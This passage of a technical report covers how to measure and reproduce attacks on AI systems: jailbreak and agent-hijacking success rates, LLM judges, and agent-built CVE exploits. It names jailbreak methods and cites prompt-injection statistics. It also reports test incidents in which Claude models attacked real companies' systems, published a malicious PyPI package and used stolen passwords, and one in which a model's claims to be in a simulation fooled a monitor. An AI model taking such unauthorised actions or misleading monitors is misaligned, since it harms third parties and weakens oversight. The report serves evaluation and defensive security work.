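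This standard is hard to meet for attacks that succeed only slightly more than half the time. An attack that works 60% of the time has only a 13% chance of succeeding at least 15 times in 20. With 100 attempts, its chance of succeeding at least 59 times is about 62%. A vendor who insisted on statistical proof would either need many more attempts or reject many attacks that meet the threshold.

Checking only whether at least half of the attempts succeeded has the opposite problem. An attack that works 40% of the time will pass this test in 37% of experiments with ten attempts. If the reporter runs three sets of ten and submits only the best, the chance rises to 75%. The reporter should therefore fix the number of attempts in advance and include all of them in the report. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping every prompt and response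 in order, along with failed calls and retries.

### Is 50% a sensible threshold?

OpenAI requires some attacks on agents to work at least half the time. The best argument for such a rule is the time it takes to check reports. Suppose each attempt takes two minutes to set up. If an attack works half the time, five attempts give a 97% chance of seeing it succeed at least once, and they take ten minutes. If it works 1% of the time, even a 95% chance requires 299 attempts, which take about ten hours, and the vendor has to repeat them for each proposed fix.

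Some attackers get only one chance. If someone sends a malicious document to one company director and the attack fails, the director's security staff may find the document and warn others. For this attacker, an exploit that works 10% of the time is much less useful than one that works 90% of the time.

But many attackers can choose how many people to target. If an attack works one time in ten and the attacker sends it to 50 independent targets, the chance that it succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. On average, it succeeds against five of them. An attack that works half the time but can reach only one person does less damage, yet only that attack meets the threshold. Anthropic makes a similar point in its system card, using one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. Even with a 1% success rate, that email would compromise about ten people.

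A low success rate may also mean that the tester worded the attack poorly. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by CAISI (the US government's AI testing centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute), reports tests of an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a set of simulated offices, banks and other settings. The best existing attack worked 11% of the time. Researchers then wrote new attacks for this model, and the best one worked 81% of the time on tasks they had not used to develop it. A vendor who rejected the original attack because it worked less than 50% of the time would have dismissed a weakness that others could exploit much more reliably.

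The 50% rule is therefore easier to defend as a way to limit triage work than as a measure of severity. A vendor could get much of the same benefit by asking for a script that repeats the attack against a test account. Running the attack three hundred times this way would take little staff time, and the vendor would no longer have to exclude an attack that works one time in ten.

### When attempts are not independent

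The 99.5% figure is correct if the attack succeeds or fails independently against each target. Suppose instead that all 50 targets work at one company, whose mail filter has a 10% chance of letting the email through to everyone and otherwise blocks it for everyone, and that the attack always works if the email arrives. Each person still has a 10% chance of becoming a victim, and the average number of victims is still five, but the chance of at least one success is only 10%.

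A tester's repeated attempts can depend on each other. If the tester repeats a request in the same conversation, the earlier refusal stays in the model's context and may lead it to refuse again. A product may also return a stored copy of its first answer. At temperature 0 on an otherwise idle server, 100 attempts may all produce the same answer and so provide only as much evidence as one.

Accounts can differ too, for example if a company releases a new version to some users first. Suppose a tester makes m attempts on each account, n in total, and the results on one account have a correlation of ρ with each other. The attempts then carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

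n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

If ρ is 0.5, spreading 100 attempts over four accounts gives about as much information as eight independent attempts, while spreading them over 50 accounts gives about as much as 67. The tester therefore learns more from the same number of attempts by using more accounts, if the product's rules allow it.

### Success rates over several attempts

CAISI took five harmful tasks, such as running a malicious program or emailing a user's files to a stranger, and tried each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attack had had the same independent 57% chance on each attempt, as the simple formula assumes, the rate after 25 would have been almost exactly 100%.

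The most likely explanation is that some combinations of attack and task almost never work, while others work easily. Repeating the attack helps only where it has some chance of success. So 25 failures against the office assistant with the request "summarise this document" don't rule out success with a different request. CAISI also warns against relying on the average, because emailing a harmless message and stealing a user's files count equally towards it.

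The difference is even larger in figures that VentureBeat took from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model controlled a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6%. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt. Safeguards lowered the rate after 200 attempts to 57.1%.

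In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. If the attempts were independent, this result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.5%. The result also applies only to that environment, as the results for the graphical interface show.

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports much lower rates, on a collection of 1,804 attacks that the security company Gray Swan had assembled from public competitions:

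| Model | After 1 attempt | After 10 attempts | After 15 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts. Fable 5.1's results are strong, but Gray Swan had chosen attacks that worked well against other models. CAISI's experience with Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggests that attacks written specifically for Fable 5.1 might do better. Anthropic has since replaced the model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so a tester can't assume that the same rates apply to the current one.

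The card also concludes that passing requests to the older Opus 4.8 does not weaken protection on this benchmark. Attacks succeeded in one of 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 answered and four of 5,471 that Fable 5.1 answered. Those rates are almost equal, but so few successes are weak evidence for that conclusion. The Wilson intervals are about 0.01% to 0.34% for Opus 4.8 and 0.03% to 0.19% for Fable 5.1, so either model could be several times as vulnerable as the other.

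With enough attempts, someone will usually succeed at least once. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running 13 models, an average of about 19,000 attempts per model. They succeeded at least once against every model. With that many attempts, there is a 95% chance of at least one success even if each attempt has only a 1 in 6,400 chance of working. The number of successes differed sharply between models and is more informative than the fact that each model failed at least once.

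The number of attempts can even change which attack looks better. Nguyen and colleagues compared two jailbreaks on the model Vicuna. One, DeepInception, wraps a harmful request in a science-fiction story, and the other repeatedly rewrites the request. DeepInception had a success rate of 32% with one response per request, and rewriting had a rate of 64% with up to 25. When both were allowed up to five responses, DeepInception's rate rose to 66% and rewriting's fell to 16%. The researchers also reduced rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change.

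### Mistakes in judging success

All these rates depend on a reliable success check. In the office-assistant test, the tester can look for the code word in the outside server's log. A jailbreak's success is harder to check, because someone has to decide whether the model's answer really helps with the forbidden request. Researchers usually leave that decision to a program or another language model, called a judge.

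Nguyen and colleagues tested eight jailbreaks on three small models with 50 harmful requests and compared three judges. The first judge counted any answer without a familiar refusal phrase as a success. The second was a classifier trained on people's preferences between answers. The third was the language model Qwen3-30B, which scored how specific and convincing each answer was.

The judges' results differed most for an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its measured success rate was 96.0% with the phrase list, 62.7% with the classifier and 2.7% with Qwen3. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which is not a refusal but gives an attacker nothing useful.

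Qwen3 was not always the strictest judge. It counted DeepInception as successful in 37.3% of cases, while the classifier counted none. The researchers had no independent set of correct verdicts, so they could not calculate how often each judge was wrong.

As with membership inference, false positives matter most when real successes are rare. If an attack works 2% of the time, a judge that recognises 95% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures will report a success in 6.8% of attempts, and about 72% of those reports will be false.

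Repeated attempts make a false success more likely, because the judge can err on each one. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers will report at least one false success in about 39.5% of sets of 50 harmless answers and 63% of sets of 100.

This makes another of Nguyen and colleagues' results hard to interpret. They sent the 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak. With one answer per request, none of the judges counted a success. With 100 answers per request at temperature 0.8, a common default, the phrase list counted at least one success for every request, the classifier for 80% of requests and Qwen3 for 50%.

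Qwen3's figure of roughly 50% could come from a model that gave a harmful answer 0.7% of the time, or from a judge that wrongly flagged 0.7% of the answers from a model that never gave a harmful one. The best evidence that the effect is real is the researchers' own reading of the answers, which found a success for about 42% of the requests. They describe this check as informal and subjective, but it agreed well with Qwen3's verdicts. A vendor who tested each request only once would probably have missed these failures.

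### Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row

Monteuuis and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks that seem to work do so consistently. They used four methods of finding jailbreaks (Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo) on five models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. Two versions of Meta's Llama Guard judged whether the responses were harmful. A jailbreak usually counts as successful after one harmful verdict, but the researchers required up to ten in a row.

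Requiring ten verdicts lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. PAIR's rate, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The attacks' ranking did not change, so the usual method could still identify the strongest attack even though it gave higher rates.

However, the fall disappeared when the researchers set the judge's temperature to 0, and one verdict gave exactly the same success rate as ten. If the model under attack had written a new answer for each verdict, some answers would probably have been harmless and the rate would still have fallen. This suggests that the judge was grading the same answer ten times, so the test measures the judge's consistency more than the jailbreak's.

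An example from the paper shows how this can happen. Suppose seven of ten answers are clearly harmful, and the judge calls each of the other three harmful half the time. With one verdict per answer, the average success rate is 85%. If the same answers count as successes only when the judge calls them harmful ten times in a row, the average is almost exactly 70%, because each borderline answer has only about a one in 1,000 chance of meeting that standard.

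The paper is also inconsistent about the effect of the judge's temperature. According to its introduction, a higher temperature inflates success rates by up to 54 points, but its results show a fall of 15 to 54 points. In the largest case, Crescendo's rate with ten verdicts dropped from 86% to 32%. A fall makes more sense for this test, since a more random judge is more likely to give at least one harmless verdict in ten.

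The sample size is unclear too. One passage mentions ten prompts, while the appendix gives 1,000, each with five random seeds. Almost all the reported percentages are even numbers, which would fit ten prompts with five seeds each, or 50 results. With 50 results, a rate of 80% would have a Wilson interval of about 67% to 89%, compared with 79% to 81% for 5,000 results. Even the wider interval may be too narrow, because five results from the same prompt are unlikely to be independent.

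Another of the paper's experiments is closer to what a triager needs. While searching for jailbreaks, the researchers kept only those that passed ten checks in a row, and they describe sending the prompt to the model again for each check. This raised the share of jailbreaks that later survived ten verdicts by 12 to 30 percentage points. To measure an exploit's reproduction rate directly, a tester would have the model write a new answer for each attempt, grade every answer with the judge at temperature 0, and read a sample of them to find the judge's mistakes.

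## Independent re-runs of published exploits

A tester who repeats an exploit a hundred times on one machine learns how often it works there. But the attempts all share the same installation and success check, so a mistake in either affects every result. A second party can find such mistakes by rebuilding the environment and running the exploit again. For example, they may find that the exploit needs a file only the first tester had, or that the success check reports success even when the exploit fails.

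A second party can run the published files to test whether they work as claimed, or rewrite the exploit from its description to test whether the description is complete. Both methods require software that the second party can install, so this kind of evidence is rarely available for hosted products such as Copilot.

### Four conditions for a confirmed exploit

Bo Chen, the sole author of *From Runnable to Verifiable*, audited exploits that language models had helped to write. The audit, from August 2026, checks for four things:

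| Condition | How to test it | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A signal appears, such as a crash or a success message | Run the exploit on the vulnerable version | The exploit does nothing |
| The signal matches the described flaw | Compare the effect with the CVE's description | The exploit triggers some other problem |
| The signal is absent on harmless input | Run a negative control | The check reports success for any input |
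| The signal is absent on the patched version | Run a patched comparison | The effect has nothing to do with the flaw that the patch fixed |

An exploit is strictly confirmed only if it meets all four conditions. Bo Chen wrote down the expected effect of each flaw before running anything, so the results could not influence what counted as a match.

A negative control should be as close to the exploit as possible. If the exploit is a malformed image, a valid image of the same format and size is a better control than an empty file, which the program may reject before it reaches the faulty code. The tester also has to remove traces of earlier runs, such as old marker files. The system in *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) deletes these files before each attempt to run a system command.

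Ideally, the two versions in a patched comparison differ only in the fix. If the new release also renames a function, the exploit may fail because it cannot find that function. The exploit also produces no signal if the patched program doesn't start. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), which evaluates patches written by language models, therefore also runs the project's ordinary tests on the patched program. It runs each exploit ten times because some flaws show up only occasionally, although ten runs can still miss a rare one.

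A signal that persists on the patched version doesn't always mean the exploit is bad. *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) describes an agent that found inputs that crashed patched programs, and suggests that either the patch was incomplete or the agent had found a different flaw. A triager should therefore check where the program crashes on each version before dismissing the exploit.

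### Running other people's files

Bo Chen searched for research on using language models to reproduce, exploit or repair real vulnerabilities, and ended up with 104 papers. Only 59 had published files that anyone could still reach. Two more had links that expired between the first check and the download.

Bo Chen then tried to run the files from 18 of the 59 papers. Ten sets completed their workflow unmodified, and an eleventh did so after some missing software was installed. The other seven failed, mostly because they lacked a usable list of required software or depended on outside services or data. The 11 successes show only that the files run and don't confirm the papers' results.

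The rest of the audit covers a single collection of 102 CVEs. In *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification*, Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino (2025) had language models build a test environment for each CVE, then write an exploit and a test of whether it had worked. When something failed, the model received the error messages and tried again. The researchers reported success for 71 CVEs, more than a dozen of them in TensorFlow. This process can easily go wrong when the model has to produce a crash, because crashing the program directly may be simpler than exploiting the flaw.

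In 58 of the 102 cases, the CVE number in the script differed from the one on its folder. Some of these scripts tested the wrong flaw. For example, the folder for CVE-2023-25668, a TensorFlow flaw, contained a test for CVE-2023-25676. Bo Chen gives only two such examples, so it is unclear how many scripts had the wrong test and how many only had the wrong label.

| Check | Cases with a result | Met the condition | Did not |
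|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Signal appeared | 87 runs | 34 | 53 |
| Signal matched the described flaw | 34 | 23 | 11 |
| Signal absent on harmless input | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Signal absent on the patched version | 30 | 10 | 20 |

Two cases met every condition. One was CVE-2025-30223 in Beego, a toolkit for building websites. Version 2.3.5 put an attacker's script into a web page unchanged, while version 2.3.6 turned it into harmless text.

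The results also show why a tester needs both comparisons. Three signals were absent on harmless input but still appeared on the patched version. Two others were absent on the patched version but appeared on harmless input, as would happen if a script only checked the program's version number and printed a warning.

### A test that crashed every version

The OpenSSL case shows that a bad exploit can look convincing. OpenSSL is a widely used encryption library, and CVE-2020-1967 is a flaw that lets an attacker crash a program using the library by sending a malformed message while setting up an encrypted connection. Lotfi and colleagues counted this flaw as reproduced after six rounds of corrections.

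When Bo Chen ran the script, it crashed the vulnerable version of OpenSSL, as expected from the CVE's description. It also crashed version 1.1.1g, which contains the official fix. The script called an OpenSSL function directly, without sending a malformed message, and passed it an empty value where the function needed a connection, which could crash any version. A comment in the script contained the words "simulate vulnerability".

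A negative control might not have caught this mistake, because the function would probably have worked if the script had passed it a valid connection. The exploit also involved no attacker, since the program had only crashed itself, as in the Windows reports that Raymond Chen collects.

The TensorFlow exploits did little better. Nine produced a signal. The signal matched the described flaw in three cases and disappeared on the patched version in three others. None of the nine had a negative control. The table of results gives six cases in which the signal persisted on the patched version, but the text gives five.

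The audit does not explain the TensorFlow failures. They may have occurred because the audit's search for signals included phrases such as "runtime error" and "assertion failed", which a repaired library might also print when it correctly rejects a bad input. Whatever the cause, someone using one of these scripts to check an updated copy of TensorFlow could wrongly conclude that the update had not worked.

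Success checks can also miss a working exploit. Log4Shell (CVE-2021-44228), a flaw in a Java logging library, lets attackers run code. The collection's exploit for it ran its code and printed "Hello, world!", but the success check tested for a marker file that the exploit never created.

### What a "triggered" verdict is worth

Many of the scripts print their own verdict on whether they triggered the vulnerability. Bo Chen compared these verdicts with the 30 patched comparisons:

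| Script's verdict | Signal absent on the patched version | Signal still present |
|---|---:|---:|
| "Triggered" | 6 | 11 |
| No such verdict | 4 | 9 |

If we treat a signal as genuine when the patch removes it, the scripts recognised six of the ten genuine signals, a sensitivity of 60%. They correctly gave no "triggered" verdict for nine of the other 20, a specificity of 45%. A "triggered" verdict therefore multiplies the odds that a signal is genuine by:

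sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity) = 0.60 ÷ 0.55 = 1.09

Before a triager reads the verdict, the odds that the signal is genuine are 10 to 20, or a 33% chance. After a "triggered" verdict, they are 6 to 11, or 35%. After any other verdict, the chance is 31%. The triager therefore learns almost nothing from the verdict. A positive result from a check with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity would multiply the odds by 95.

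With only 30 cases, the true figures could be quite different. The 95% confidence intervals are 31% to 83% for sensitivity and 26% to 66% for specificity. Even at the upper end of both intervals, a "triggered" verdict would multiply the odds by only about 2.4, raising the chance from 33% to 55%.

The definition of a genuine signal is also broad. Of the ten signals that the patch removed, five did not match the described flaw. Two of the remaining five also appeared on harmless input, and another had no meaningful harmless version to test, leaving the two confirmed cases.

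### How far to trust the audit

Bo Chen describes all the results as exploratory. Nearly all the exploits came from one collection, so the failure rates may not apply to exploits from other tools, let alone to handwritten ones.

Deciding whether a signal matches a flaw also takes judgement. One exploit targeted CVE-2024-4340 in sqlparse, a library for reading database queries. The exploit's signal disappeared on harmless input and on the patched version, yet Bo Chen ruled that the signal did not match the described flaw. The ruling may be right, but someone else might have disagreed.

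Many cases also lack some of the checks, and only 14 of the 34 signals have a clear result from both the negative control and the patched comparison. Another seven matched the described flaw and failed none of the checks they received, so the number of confirmed exploits could be from two to nine out of 34, if the existing results are correct.

Some of the "patched" versions may not have contained the patch, because Bo Chen built several of them by installing updates from old Linux software archives that no longer offered the fix. A signal that persists in a build without the fix is uninformative, because the tester has run the vulnerable version twice. The paper doesn't report how many of the 20 persistent signals this affects. If it affects five, then excluding them leaves 25 signals, of which 15 (60%) persisted.

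The audit is also a little unfair to the original researchers. According to Lotfi and colleagues, one column in the results records only manual checks, which the researchers made when automatic tests were impossible or had failed. The auditors took that column to mean that the researchers never checked for the effects described in the CVEs. The researchers did have automatic tests, but the audit found that many of them were poor.

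### Agents that reproduce CVEs

Reproducing a vulnerability by hand can take an expert days or weeks, so several teams have built agents to do it. The agents' success rates range from about 20% to more than 80%, partly because the teams define success differently.

*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) presents CVE-GENIE, a system that installs the vulnerable software, writes an exploit and then writes a program called a verifier to test it. The verifier prints a fixed piece of text, the flag, if its checks indicate that the exploit worked. A second model reviews the verifier, because a badly written one could print the flag even when the exploit failed.

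This review made the verifier for the sqlparse flaw stricter. Very deeply nested input makes the library call itself until Python stops it with a "RecursionError". The first verifier accepted any failed run that printed that word, which the exploit could have printed itself. After the review, the verifier also checked that the installed version was vulnerable and that the error came from sqlparse's own code. It still didn't run the exploit on the patched version.

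CVE-GENIE reproduced 428 of 841 CVEs (51%) in up to three tries, at an average cost of $2.77 each. For AI and machine learning platforms, it reproduced 22 of 38. In a test with 15 CVEs that the full system could reproduce, removing the reviewing models cut the successes to eight and raised false reproductions by 47%. Since 47% is seven out of 15, the other seven were presumably all false reproductions. When the real software wouldn't install, an agent sometimes built a simplified imitation and used that instead.

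Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present the second system, Cve2PoC, in *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction*. They state that an exploit must fail on the patched version, but none of the three checks they describe tests for this. The first looks for errors when the script runs. The second searches the output for success messages, which the agent writes into the exploit. If the result is still unclear, a language model decides. This is much like the kind of check that performed badly in Bo Chen's audit, so the true success rate may be well below the reported one.

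Some of the same researchers had used a stricter standard in *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). They tested three existing agents on 80 flaws in web software and confirmed every success by hand.

| Agent | Test set | Success rate | What counted as success |
|---|---|---:|---|
| CVE-GENIE | 841 CVEs from 2024 and 2025 | 51% | A verifier printed the flag and a second model approved the verifier |
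| Cve2PoC | 387 flaws in JavaScript packages | 82.9% | The script ran, and a success message or a language model indicated success |
| Cve2PoC | 230 flaws in Go, JavaScript and Python software | 54.3% | Same as above |
| OpenHands, the best agent in the web study | 80 web flaws | 22.5% within three tries | People confirmed that the exploit worked |

In one test in the web study, the researchers told the agents where each flaw was and asked only for an exploit. The best agent's scripts ran without errors in 70.0% of cases but triggered the flaw in only 21.3%, so counting every script that ran as a success would have more than tripled the success rate.

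The test sets also differ. About 39% of the JavaScript flaws were prototype pollution, in which an attacker alters the template that other objects inherit from. Cve2PoC reported success on 96% of these. The best agent in the web study also did well on this type, with 63%, but reproduced none of the flaws that involve manipulated database queries. In Cve2PoC's tests, OpenHands scored 55.8% on the JavaScript set and 22.2% on the mixed set, though with a different language model.

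A system's success rate can change greatly when someone else runs it. PoCGen, an earlier tool for JavaScript packages, had a reported success rate of 77%, but it reached only 7.8% when another team tested it. That team used a different set of flaws and gave every system in the comparison the same language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, which may not have suited PoCGen. The gap needs an explanation before anyone relies on either figure.

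These studies used models such as o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, and newer models would probably do better. Even so, a triager who uses an agent to sort incoming reports should not reject a report because the agent failed to reproduce it. CVE-GENIE failed on almost half of a set of published vulnerabilities, and 198 of its 413 failures came from running out of time or money. It also did worse with less information, reproducing only nine of the 15 CVEs from the description alone when it could reproduce all 15 with full details.

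A better success check would be outside the control of both the exploit and its author. Shakevsky and colleagues built such a check into their system, where it sets a new challenge inside the test environment for the exploit to solve. For example, to test whether an exploit can read protected files, the check could plant a canary in one and require the exploit to return it. Reviewers then only have to examine one check per type of impact and one environment per setup, which is much less work than reviewing every exploit.

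### Rebuilding jailbreaks from papers

Jailbreaks usually have no patched version to compare with, so a second party mainly checks whether the success rate is similar. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, had language models read papers about jailbreaks and rebuild 30 attacks as working programs. They then tested each attack on the model its paper had used, with settings as close to the original as possible.

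On average, the rebuilt attacks' success rates were only 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, because large differences in opposite directions cancelled out. The gaps ranged from −16 to +20 points, and their average size, ignoring direction, was 5.7 points. Three of the listed gaps don't match the success rates beside them, though correcting them would change little.

A gap of 5.7 points may still mean the attack reproduced quite well. If each test used 50 harmful requests, two runs of an attack with a true success rate of 80% would differ by about 6 points on average by chance alone. With 500 requests, the difference would be about 2 points.

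The average is also higher because the researchers corrected mistakes on only one side. If an attack scored more than ten points below its paper's result, they had another agent look for mistakes and repair them, but they did not do this for attacks that scored above their papers' results. The repairs improved the average gap for six attacks from −16.2 to −7.6 points. Without the repairs, the average gap across all attacks would have been about −1.5 points.

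Four rebuilt attacks had success rates more than ten percentage points above the published ones, which is also a failure to reproduce the original results. The largest increase, from 68% to 88%, came partly from better handling of retries. That makes the rebuilt version a stronger attack, so its result doesn't confirm the published rate.

Fang and colleagues also rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the original code as well. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, compared with 77.0% in the papers. For one attack, the code raised the success rate by 48.6 percentage points. The researchers had chosen some of these attacks because the rebuilt versions' results differed most from the published ones, so the code may usually make less difference. Still, someone who rebuilds an attack from the paper alone and gets a low success rate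 can't tell whether the published rate was exaggerated or the paper left out a necessary detail.

A re-run may also use a different judge from the original study. In three cases, people graded the original answers and GPT-4o graded the new ones. Judges can disagree widely about the same answers, so a similar success rate is weaker evidence of reproduction in these cases.

### Keeping re-runs away from real systems

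A re-run is a real attack on a test system, and it can reach other systems if the tester makes a mistake. In September 2026, Anthropic published a review of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

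Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which the made-up target company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the practice machine, so it attacked the real company and gained access to several hundred rows of its data. Testers can avoid this by using addresses ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve for testing.

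In another test, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions for employees to install a Python package that did not exist. It created a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to PyPI, the public site where most Python users get software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used passwords from that system to get further into the company's systems.

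Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. In its first account, in July, it also suggested that clearer instructions about which systems the model could attack would probably have helped. The September review gives reason to doubt that instructions are enough. When researchers replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. But giving Mythos 5 clearer evidence that it was on the real internet had little effect until the evidence was unambiguous.

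Monitoring can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first search of its records of about 141,000 test runs missed the fourth incident. In a later experiment, a monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the PyPI attack, because it also accepted Mythos 5's repeated claims to be in a simulation.

Anthropic recommends checking every possible route to the internet before a test begins. For a re-run, the tester can try to reach an outside address from each machine in the test environment and confirm that every attempt fails. An agent that reproduces CVEs usually needs the internet to download old software, so the tester can let it install everything and then disconnect the environment before running the exploit. If the exploit has to contact an outside server to prove it worked, the tester can put a substitute server inside the isolated network.

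Bo Chen ran each exploit in a container with limited memory and no special privileges, and directed all attack traffic at other containers in the study. These restrictions may have stopped some exploits from working, so a tester who gets no signal in such an environment should confirm that the exploit can still reach its intended target.

Some tests need a live internet connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online. A firewall that allows only a short list of approved addresses would be safer than an open connection, but the list should exclude any site where the agent can publish files.

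## Records of reports and known vulnerabilities

Researchers who re-run published exploits can choose which ones to test, but a company that invites reports has to handle whatever it receives. The company's records give some idea of how many reports lead to a fix.

### Google's rewards for AI bugs

Brown and Jaycox wrote in December 2024 that Google's reward programme for generative AI bugs had received over 140 reports and paid more than $50,000 in its first year. About one report in six led a product team to make a change, which is close to the rate across Google's other reward programmes.

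The other five in six reports were not all mistaken. Some may have described real effects that were too rare for Google's staff to reproduce. Many researchers also found bugs that the programme excluded, especially jailbreaks, so even a jailbreak that worked every time could be among the five in six. Google pays only the first person to report a bug, and paying for jailbreaks would have meant deciding when two differently worded prompts were the same bug.

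These figures are now out of date. Google launched a separate reward programme for AI in October 2025, and TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* puts that year's total for AI vulnerabilities at $890,000. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* attributes over $400,000 of this to one invitation-only event in Tokyo, where researchers filed more than 70 reports. That is roughly $5,700 per report. The review doesn't give the total number of AI reports for the year, so it's unclear whether the rate is still one in six.

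### 149 vulnerabilities in deployment software

Unlike Google's totals, public vulnerability databases show what kinds of flaw people found, at least in open-source software. In *An Exploratory Study of Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Deployment Projects*, Rahman, Skjellum and Zhang examined software that puts trained models into service automatically. They searched Google for "machine learning deployment projects", went through the top 100 results and kept the open-source projects with entries in GitHub's advisory database. This left 12 projects with 149 vulnerabilities in total, 46% of which were rated critical (25) or high (43).

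Two of the researchers separately sorted the vulnerabilities by consequence. The paper gives percentages, and the counts here follow from them:

| Consequence | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unauthorised access to the deployment system | 93 | 62.4% |
| Injection of malicious content | 16 | 10.7% |
| Exposure of sensitive information | 14 | 9.4% |
| Redirection to the wrong destination | 7 | 4.7% |
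| Denial of service | 6 | 4.0% |
| Incorrect authentication of users | 4 | 2.7% |
| Sessions that do not expire | 4 | 2.7% |
| Ineffective secrets, such as access tokens | 3 | 2.0% |
| Incorrect set-up of infrastructure | 1 | 0.7% |
| Incorrect content on the screen | 1 | 0.7% |

One of the vulnerabilities was in Apache Airflow, which runs sequences of tasks such as preparing data and training a model. A default setting gave all users privileges they didn't need, and the flaw scored 9.3. The developers fixed it by changing the default to deny access.

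The ten categories don't include code execution. Someone who gets into a system built to run tasks may well be able to run their own, but the table doesn't show how many of the 93 access flaws allow this. Sorting the entries also took judgement. The two researchers' agreement score was 0.63, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the first author settled the disputes. Unauthorised access would probably be the largest category under any sorting, but the order of the smaller ones could easily change.

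### What the databases leave out

An advisory database contains only flaws that someone found and published. Rahman and colleagues also dropped every project without an advisory, which excludes software that nobody had tested and software whose maintainers don't publish advisories. Reports that maintainers rejected, including any rejected by mistake, are also missing, as are reports awaiting a decision.

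Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) cites Dong and colleagues' large study of such "silent" fixes, made for flaws that never received a CVE.

These gaps can mislead readers about which flaws are common. Suppose a project has 100 flaws that let strangers log in and 100 that let hidden text steer its model. If 80 of the login flaws and five of the others each lead to an advisory, login flaws will account for 94% of the advisories but only half of the flaws.

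Records of AI flaws can be hard to find even when the flaws have a CVE. Ayala and Garcia (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories*, collected reports from Huntr, a reward programme for open-source AI software. The National Vulnerability Database lacked 44.4% of the CVEs assigned to those flaws, partly because its staff had fallen behind in 2024.

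About 72% of the AI flaws from Huntr had a high or critical rating, compared with 46% in the deployment study. People who report for money have a reason to look for severe flaws and argue for high ratings, so the difference doesn't mean the software on Huntr is worse.

Ayala and Garcia also found that maintainers had fixed 50.5% of the AI flaws, compared with 99.7% of flaws in other software. They suggest that AI flaws are harder to repair, which may be true, but maintainers also had less time to fix them. The AI reports date from September 2023 to February 2025, and the others date from the two years before. The results are also preliminary.

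### Why reviewers reject reports

Few programmes publish the AI reports they reject, so the evidence on rejection comes mainly from reports about software in general. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,942 public reports from HackerOne, a platform that many companies use to receive reports and pay rewards. Reviewers had rejected 1,400 of them, or 14%. The share among all reports, including unpublished ones, is probably much higher, because reporters and companies choose which reports to publish and have little reason to publish an ordinary rejection.

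The researchers sorted the reasons for rejecting reports in one common category, exposed information. Reviewers could not reproduce the behaviour described in some reports. Other reports were duplicates, concerned another company's software or fell outside the programme's scope. In many cases, the exposed information was harmless, such as a version number, a public file or a placeholder password. Reviewers also rejected real findings that had too little impact. Reports marked "invalid" in these records therefore often described the behaviour correctly but did not require the company to act.

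Zheng and colleagues then asked GPT-5 to sort reports from all categories. It recognised 91% of the valid reports but only 28% of the invalid ones. Its overall accuracy was 82%, lower than the 86% that a program would have scored by accepting every report. The model did much better when it was shown similar past reports, with the reasons for any rejections. In the exposed-information category, the share of invalid reports it recognised rose from 29% to 86%.

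### Does a reporter's reputation matter?

HackerOne gives each reporter a reputation score. Reporters gain seven points for a report that the company resolves, lose five for one it marks "not applicable", and lose ten for spam. Zheng and colleagues used a measure of text similarity to find 259 pairs of nearly identical reports with different outcomes. The reporter with the higher score got the better outcome in 155 pairs (60%) and the worse one in 66 (25%). The scores were equal in the other 38. Excluding these ties, the higher-scoring reporter did better 70% of the time.

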